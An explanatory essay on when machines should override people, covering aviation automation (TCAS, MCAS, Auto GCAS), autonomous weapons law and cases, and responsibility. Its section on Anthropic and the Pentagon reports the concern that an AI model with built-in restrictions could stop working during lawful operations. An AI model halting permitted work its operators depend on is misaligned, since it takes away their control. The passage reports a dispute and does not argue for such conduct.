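Pilots often fail to follow collision-avoidance advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent, the pilots did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. The share followed was much higher 12 seconds after the order, so some pilots were just slow, but almost a third of responses were still wrong by then. FlightGlobal adds that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, and that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, said it was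 "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety.

Pilots report higher compliance. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. Pilots who respond late or too gently may still count that as following the advisory, which could explain part of the gap. The most common reason for not following one, in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft.

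### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late one evening, a Russian Tupolev with 60 passengers and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the events. While his colleague rested, one controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations. Maintenance work had left him without visual conflict warnings or direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through.

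The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev was nosing down, TCAS ordered it to climb and the Boeing to descend. A co-pilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller, who could not see the TCAS orders, then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

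The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. TCAS would also have separated them if both crews had obeyed it. The two instructions were dangerous only together, so the crews needed to know beforehand which one took priority.

The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual treated controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. An international document told pilots to use their best judgement. Even after the crash, according to DW, Russian officials said their pilots were expected to weigh both sources, while European officials said pilots had to obey TCAS. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii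 2937* (Albright, 2012) recounts that two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had already nearly collided in much the same way in January 2001.

The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but added that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". At night, with the aircraft closing at 365 metres a second, neither crew could judge by eye whether their manoeuvre would work. The Tupolev's crew also could not know what TCAS had ordered the Boeing to do, although they could have inferred that it was probably the opposite of their own order.

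TCAS could reverse an advisory during an encounter only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction and met other conditions. Two aircraft descending side by side did not meet these requirements. A later version of the software improved the logic for this situation, according to an FAA booklet. Airbus has also developed a function that helps crews follow advisories accurately.

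### Limits on what the pilot can command

Flight envelope protection works through the controls. On an Airbus in its normal mode, holding the stick fully back gives at most the steepest safe angle of attack, and holding it fully to one side gives at most 67 degrees of bank. A pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can therefore pull as hard as possible without judging how close the wings are to a stall. The Boeing 777 has a softer limit. Its controls become heavier near the edge of safe flight, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

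The hard limit depends on accurate sensor readings. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading because it differed from the other two, and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later switched off one of the air data units, which removed the protection. The descent had started from 31,000 feet, so they had time to work this out.

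### Automatic recovery in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or watch a target for too long. The computer continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up. It compares that path with a digital terrain map and performs the maneuver only when the path would come too close to the ground.

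An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses almost 600 feet of height every second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity needs about 1,600 feet to level out, not counting the safety margin and the time it takes to begin. If the pilot starts the same pull-up a second and a half earlier, at about 2,500 feet, the system does not act.

The engineers used that delay to avoid needless activations. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Flight tests suggested that pilots who were in control would nearly always pull up at least a second and a half before the last possible moment. Because the system waits until then, it mostly takes over when the pilot is not going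 to pull up. It also needs no action from the pilot, as Defence Blog notes, so it works when the pilot is unconscious.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, once credited the anti-crash system with saving 10 pilots and nine aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel is now fitting the system to its F-16s. Tal Galor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, put the count at "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft", according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. There is presumably one more pilot than aircraft because one of the aircraft was a two-seater. This is the developer's own count, and someone has to judge for each save that the pilot would not have recovered without the system. Galor gave no figure for needless activations.

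In December 2025, the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS blacked out in a hard manoeuvre, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Another F-16 without the system crashed into the sea the following month. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming that crash on the missing system, since Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed. The system is hard to install on Taiwan's older aircraft because they have analogue flight controls. Testing of the new software was still under way in October 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

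### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines produce extra lift, which makes the nose too easy to raise. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this by tilting the horizontal tail.

In an early design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the wings were high, and it could tilt the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended it to slower flight, where the load is normal, so it removed the load condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a movement that took about nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and it could keep doing this as long as the sensor reading stayed high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used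 only one on each flight. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain trimmed it back up each time. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches to disable the automatic trim and landed safely, but they did not report everything that had happened. Indonesian investigators also found failures in maintenance.

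On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. Boeing had already told airlines to use the cut-out switches to stop MCAS, and the crew did. But the switches also disconnected the electric motor that could have raised the nose, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail by hand. They apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. American investigators agreed that MCAS had caused the dive, but said the Ethiopian report did not adequately address how the crew had handled the speed and the controls.

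Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds as an ordinary trim fault. Its tests had not reproduced the stall warning and the conflicting speed and height readings that the same faulty sensor caused. After regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and shuts down if their readings disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

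### When automatic action pays

Automatic action is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than it causes:

$$D \cdot q \cdot H > F \cdot h$$

$D$ is how often the danger arises, $q$ is the chance that the person fails to act, and $H$ is the harm that follows. $F$ is how often the machine acts when it should not, and $h$ is the average harm each time. The simple version assumes that the machine succeeds whenever it acts in a real danger. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller version that counts the misses and false alarms of both person and machine.

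The example uses invented figures to compare three systems over a million flights. It measures harm in crashes, so $H$ is 1 and $h$ is the chance that a false activation causes a crash.

| | Ground-collision system | Trim system with one sensor | Trim system with two sensors and a single push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the pilot fails to act | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Crashes prevented** | **5** | **0.1** | **0.1** |
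| False activations | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that one causes a crash | 0.1% | 40% | 1% |
| **Crashes caused** | **0.05** | **2** | **0.0005** |

The ground-collision system has the most false activations but is still easily worth having, because a few seconds of unwanted climb rarely hurt anyone. The single-sensor trim system causes 20 times as many crashes as it prevents. It would prevent as many as it causes only if crews stopped 98 per cent of its false activations.

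These figures are hard to know beforehand. Boeing in effect set $h$ far too low because it expected crews to cope. The figures can also change once the system is in service. Pilots who rely on it may act less often themselves, which raises $q$, and pilots who tire of false activations may switch it off, in which case it prevents nothing.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The time available affects $q$. A pilot who has not reacted by the last second and a half before a pull-up becomes impossible probably won't. MCAS acted in situations where the crew usually had more time, and also had a separate stall warning, so its acting for them had little benefit.

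A machine's sensors determine how often it intervenes wrongly, and their independence matters more than their number. Lufthansa's A321 had three angle-of-attack sensors, but the same ice disabled two of them. The load signal that Boeing dropped from MCAS would have been a better check than a second angle-of-attack sensor, because faults in that type of sensor do not usually affect load measurements.

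A narrow purpose makes it easier to foresee what a false activation will do. Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. But Boeing designed MCAS for rare, steep manoeuvres and then extended it to ordinary low-speed flight, including just after take-off, when an aircraft has little height to lose.

A brief intervention limits the harm when the machine is wrong. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. MCAS kept reactivating, so the crew had to counteract it every few seconds, and a single failure to do so could lead to a crash.

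Crews who know the system can stop a false activation sooner and are less likely to resist a correct one. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. The Tupolev's crew had received TCAS training, but their simulators lacked TCAS, so they had never practised following its advisories. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator training with unexpected advisories.

These systems differ in too many ways to show which of the five conditions matters most, and MCAS failed nearly all of them. The Überlingen collision does show that a well-designed machine can fail if people have not agreed when to obey it.

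### Should the pilot always be able to override?

Many pilots believe they should always be able to override the machine. They are responsible for the flight, and designers cannot foresee every combination of faults. The Lion Air captain was right to try to raise the nose, while MCAS wrongly pushed it down more than 20 times in a row. A pilot who cannot disconnect a system in that state is still responsible for the aircraft but has no means to save it.

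Systems that can overrule a pilot are meant for moments when the pilot is likely to be wrong. A disoriented fighter pilot may feel level while diving and override a correct automatic recovery, believing it to be a mistake. Working envelope protection would have kept the pilot of Air France 447 from stalling the aircraft. A pilot who ignores an order from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, also endangers everyone in the other aircraft, whose crew are counting on that pilot to follow it.

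Pilots should still have a way to stop any machine that moves the controls, because they can often detect a failed sensor more easily than the computer that relies on it. But the override should be a separate, deliberate action. A confused pilot will pull harder on the stick anyway, so that is weak evidence that the pilot has diagnosed a fault. The rule should be stricter for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because pilots can already refuse its orders by doing nothing and seldom know enough to improve on them. The existing exception for orders that would endanger the aircraft seems wide enough.

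A trader who meets a hard block has time to get a second person's consent, but a pilot near the ground does not, so one pilot must be able to use the override alone and within seconds. The Ethiopian crew used such an override, but the hand wheel meant to replace the motor was too stiff to turn.

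## Human approval before force is used

A pilot usually overrides a machine to save the aircraft. A person who approves an attack also has a legal role, because the law of armed conflict permits an attack only after somebody has made certain judgements about it.

### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts its own versions of the three rules below.

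Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be wrong.

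| Rule | What a machine can supply | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A match between an image or radar signal and known military equipment | Whether it can recognise surrender, a disabling wound or a civilian who has joined the fighting |
| Proportionality | The likely blast area and the number of people inside it | Whether anyone can state the value of an attack beforehand in a form that a program can weigh against deaths |
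| Precautions | Constant watching and a quick comparison of weapons | Whether it would notice every change that should stop the attack |

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search an area of countryside for two hours and attack any radar vehicle of a certain type. No civilians are nearby at nine o'clock, but at half past ten a family fleeing the fighting stops its car beside one of the vehicles. The drone identifies the vehicle correctly, but whether the attack is still lawful depends on the danger to the family, whom the drone may not detect, and on how much the radar matters to the enemy at that moment.

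One side of the legal argument holds that the commander can make these judgements in advance if the area is small and the time short, while the other holds that a person has to make them for each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). That is a serious problem for judging in advance, because it depends on the commander predicting those effects accurately.

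Proportionality is the hardest of the three to automate. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying an ammunition truck may save hundreds of soldiers if an enemy assault is an hour away, but may achieve almost nothing after a ceasefire offer.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although the computer may find them, rank them and time the shot. A rifle sight that times the shot fits the semi-autonomous definition, but the directive does not cover unguided munitions such as ordinary bullets.

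An operator can select a single target or a group of targets. A missile sent against a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

The directive requires that both kinds of weapon let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually or approve every shot. The commander in the drone example could meet the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to launch.

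The directive still requires the weapon, once launched, to finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The department must also test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must give approval again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

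Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The belief that it is a ban is widespread even inside the Defense Department, according to Lawfare.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. The phrase is vague because a ship under missile attack and a drone hunting for vehicles need different kinds of supervision. But outsiders cannot tell what would count as too little judgement, and officials decide that in private.

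The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it to account for AI's growing capabilities (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). No replacement appears to have been published by late November. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law that would go further than the current text. According to Liang, it would require a way to interrupt the weapon, records of how it selected targets and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the outcome is uncertain.

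Military planning is moving towards having people supervise AI systems without approving their actions first. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The doctrine cites speed as the reason but also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it.

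### When human control is meaningful

In their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control" into two conditions.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The commander has a reason not to kill the family, so the drone satisfies this condition only if the family's arrival changes what it does. The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. The drone fails this condition if nobody who approved it knew that it could not recognise civilians.

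A weapon could in principle meet both conditions without a person approving each shot, and it could fail both even with approval if the person approving sees only a green square on a screen. This makes the account more useful than asking only whether someone is in the loop. Its weakness is that it gives no measure of how responsive a weapon has to be, and every real weapon misses some reasons to hold fire.

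### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system at sea, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's crew identified the plane as an F-14 fighter, probably after picking up a military transponder signal from another aircraft. Others reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The large screens in the control room did not display its height, so sailors had to read the figure from a small display and work out whether it was rising.

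The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time, his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, and an officer suggested the aircraft might be civilian. The ship sent radio warnings, some on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no answer.

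Rogers was free to hold fire, and at first he did, letting the aircraft come closer than the 20 nautical miles at which he had first planned to shoot. But 14 months earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not fired in defence, and the Navy had ended the career of the ship's captain. Anyone in Rogers's position would have known that waiting could get his crew killed and end his own career.

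Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed correctly, but the crew misread the measurements. An automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, because the computer did not identify the aircraft, and someone would have had to specify beforehand which aircraft to treat as hostile.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March 2003, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's electronic identification did not work.

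The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not check the target against the wider picture of friendly aircraft. Their training had covered threats in general and had not concentrated on the ones Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed the target was a missile heading for them, so waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong.

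On 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Commanders had already restricted automatic firing. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped draft the original Directive 3000.09, describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). When a supposed missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire. Because the system was still set to fire automatically, the officer had unknowingly approved a launch, which came as soon as the launchers were ready.

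The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system built for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the system encountered nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. It hit, or probably hit, all nine missiles, as well as two friendly aircraft. The crews' default trust in the system should have depended on what was likely to be in the sky, but it did not.

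The losses also complicate the current directive's exemption for defensive systems that target equipment, because Patriots that were thought to be firing at equipment killed three people in crewed aircraft.

### Reports on Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, an AI program that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

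One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The sources said a sample check had found the program wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, some 3,700 people on the whole list would have been there by mistake. Checking for a male voice or face would catch a woman listed in error, but not a male police officer, a relative or someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

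The sources also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. If so, commanders set a single limit for thousands of attacks, although the law requires them to judge whether the harm would be excessive in each one.

The Israeli army rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

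Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without records of individual decisions, which the army has not published. Both accounts could be partly true if the written procedure required a careful examination and some units skipped it. If the officers are right, their approval was mostly a formality. They were not under immediate attack and did not need to decide within 20 seconds whether to strike a person asleep at home. The time limit came from the number of targets commanders wanted to attack. An officer could presumably have rejected one name, but examining every name properly would have slowed the whole operation.

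These cases are a poor sample for judging human approval, because people remember attacks that went wrong and rarely hear of the ones that someone stopped. One famous exception is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, which the computer did not take into account.

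### The case for more machine authority

Speed is the best argument for letting a weapon fire without human approval. The Earth's curve hides a missile flying at five metres from a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, it arrives 31 seconds later. If the system needs six seconds to confirm the track and the defending missile needs ten to reach its target, a person has 15 seconds to approve the launch. If ten missiles come at once, the person has a second and a half for each, about as long as the pilots in the 1947 experiment took to begin moving the controls.

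In a massed attack, a person cannot usefully approve each shot, so the decision to allow automatic fire has to come earlier. Patriot missile systems were also built for massed attacks, but they fired at friendly aircraft when no such attack was under way. That is a good reason to limit when and where crews may use the automatic setting. It does not justify requiring approval for each shot during a real attack of this kind, when waiting may mean losing the ship. The need for speed also does not justify skipping approval when the target is a person who will still be in the same house an hour later.

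The best-known argument about emotion comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who says that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers admitted mistreating civilians. Arkin argues that a machine has no such feelings and need not shoot first to protect itself. He also points to the Vincennes, where people under stress interpreted new information to fit the attack they already expected.

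Critics reply that a machine has no mercy either and will not refuse an unlawful order, so an army bent on massacre would find it more obedient than any soldier. Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends on the army. A machine with strict limits might restrain frightened soldiers in a force that tries to obey the law, but in a force that doesn't, it would remove one of the last obstacles to massacre, which is that soldiers may refuse to take part.

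A third argument is that machines may make fewer mistakes. This argument deserves great weight where tests under realistic conditions support it, but armies publish little of the evidence. The number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. A machine that cuts the share of wrong targets from 10 to 4 per cent but makes five times as many attacks hits twice as many wrong targets.

### The case for keeping a person's approval

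People understand context that nobody thought to program into a machine. Scharre describes watching a mountain pass in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six circled his team with some goats, apparently reporting their position by radio to Taliban fighters. He believed the law would have let them shoot her as a participant in the fighting. None of them considered it, but a machine that applied the legal categories perfectly might have fired.

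The need to judge context is a strong reason for human approval when people are the targets and there is time to look. A machine could be given a rule against attacking children, but a rule covers only the exceptions somebody has already thought of. A human operator can also make mistakes, and one who is tired and watching a blurred video from far away may not see that a target is a child. Context is a weak reason for human approval on the open sea, where a missile travelling at 900 metres a second has few innocent explanations.

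The dignity objection to autonomous weapons would stand even if machines made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that no one should die by the decision of a machine that cannot understand what a life is worth. Defenders of these weapons answer that an artillery shell has no such understanding either, and that gunners often kill people they never see. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because a person chooses where to aim a shell, whereas a machine searching for a type of person applies a general description to individuals nobody has considered. The argument will do little to persuade people who care only about the number of innocent deaths.

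Even some people who accept machines that kill worry about escalation. Two sides' weapons could respond to each other faster than either government can find out what started the fighting. Trading programs reacted to each other in a similar way during the Flash Crash, but an exchange was able to halt trading for five seconds, and no equivalent body could pause a war. Human crews also escalate, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but usually more slowly. A sensible division would let machines intercept incoming weapons and have a person decide whether to attack the launch site.

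The remaining objection is that nobody may be properly responsible when a machine chooses the target. The usual reply is that the commander who sent the machine is still responsible, as the American directive provides. How well that works in practice is more a question of accountability than of approval.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that directly target people, and would restrict all others. In its 2021 recommendations, it suggested limiting the types of target and the area and duration of use, using the weapons only where there are no civilians, and having them supervised by someone able to intervene. Such a treaty could still allow a ship's missile defence, but it would not allow a machine that attacks people to replace Scharre's team.

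Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

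Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

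Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus process, as others did for landmines in 1997. It would bind only the countries that joined, which probably would not include those with the most advanced weapons. It might still make such weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. Negotiating by consensus keeps the major powers involved but lets any of them delay an agreement.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

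While governments argued about a treaty, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude, which it was already using. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

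On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then had the company designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for threats such as foreign sabotage.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during one. A manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, but a commander who cannot predict when restrictions will stop a tool from working has lost some control over the operation. A contract that states the restrictions plainly would reduce that uncertainty, though the government would still have to accept them.

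Courts have divided over designations of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, that labels the company a supply chain risk. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect that restricted models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority did not question the company's motives, but held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat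 a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. The judges were interpreting a supply-chain law, so they did not have to decide whether any AI model is reliable enough to select a target without a person's approval.

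## Who answers for the outcome

When people ask who was responsible for a crash, a wrongful shooting or a ruinous trade, they may be asking who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who is liable (and so has to pay or face punishment), or who must explain what happened.

The person who causes a failure is often not the one who pays for it or has to explain it. At Knight Capital, a technician's mistake helped cause the disaster. The firm bore the loss and paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's case, and its managers had to explain why nobody had checked the technician's work. The SEC's order never names the technician. A machine can cause a failure but can't be held responsible for it, because it has no money and punishing it would achieve nothing.

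### Captain, shooter and trader

| | Autopilot | Computer-aided rifle sight | Trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest person** | The captain can lose their licence and, in some countries, face prosecution | The shooter can face a military court for knowingly firing at a civilian | The trader can lose their job, or a regulator can ban them from the industry |
| **People above** | The airline's managers answer for training and staffing | The commander answers for unlawful orders, and for crimes by subordinates that the commander should have prevented | The manager answers for weak controls |
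| **Who usually pays** | The airline, which may recover money from the manufacturer | The state | The firm |
| **The machine's maker** | Liable for defects | Often protected from claims | Answers to the firm under their contract, while the firm answers to the regulator |

Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate a dead passenger's family for proven losses up to roughly $200,000, even if nobody was at fault. It must also pay for losses above that amount unless it shows that it was not negligent or that the negligence was entirely someone else's. Families therefore get some money without waiting for a court to decide whether the crew or the autopilot failed. Employees of aircraft manufacturers rarely stand trial. American prosecutors charged one Boeing employee over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

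In war, a state may pay victims' families without admitting legal liability. The United States did so in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. The Navy punished nobody on the ship. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, so the shooter and commander may have to explain it but face no punishment. The maker of a military rifle sight is better protected from lawsuits than the maker of a civilian autopilot, because American courts reject most claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

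Financial regulators have gone furthest in naming a responsible manager beforehand. Since 2016, British rules have given each senior manager of a bank a stated area of responsibility. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. Although he had not written the software, he had failed to check well enough whether the supplier was ready. ESMA similarly holds a firm that buys a trading algorithm fully responsible for the program.

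### Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A programmer who writes every rule can do this in principle. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its user can predict it. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that ordinary ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

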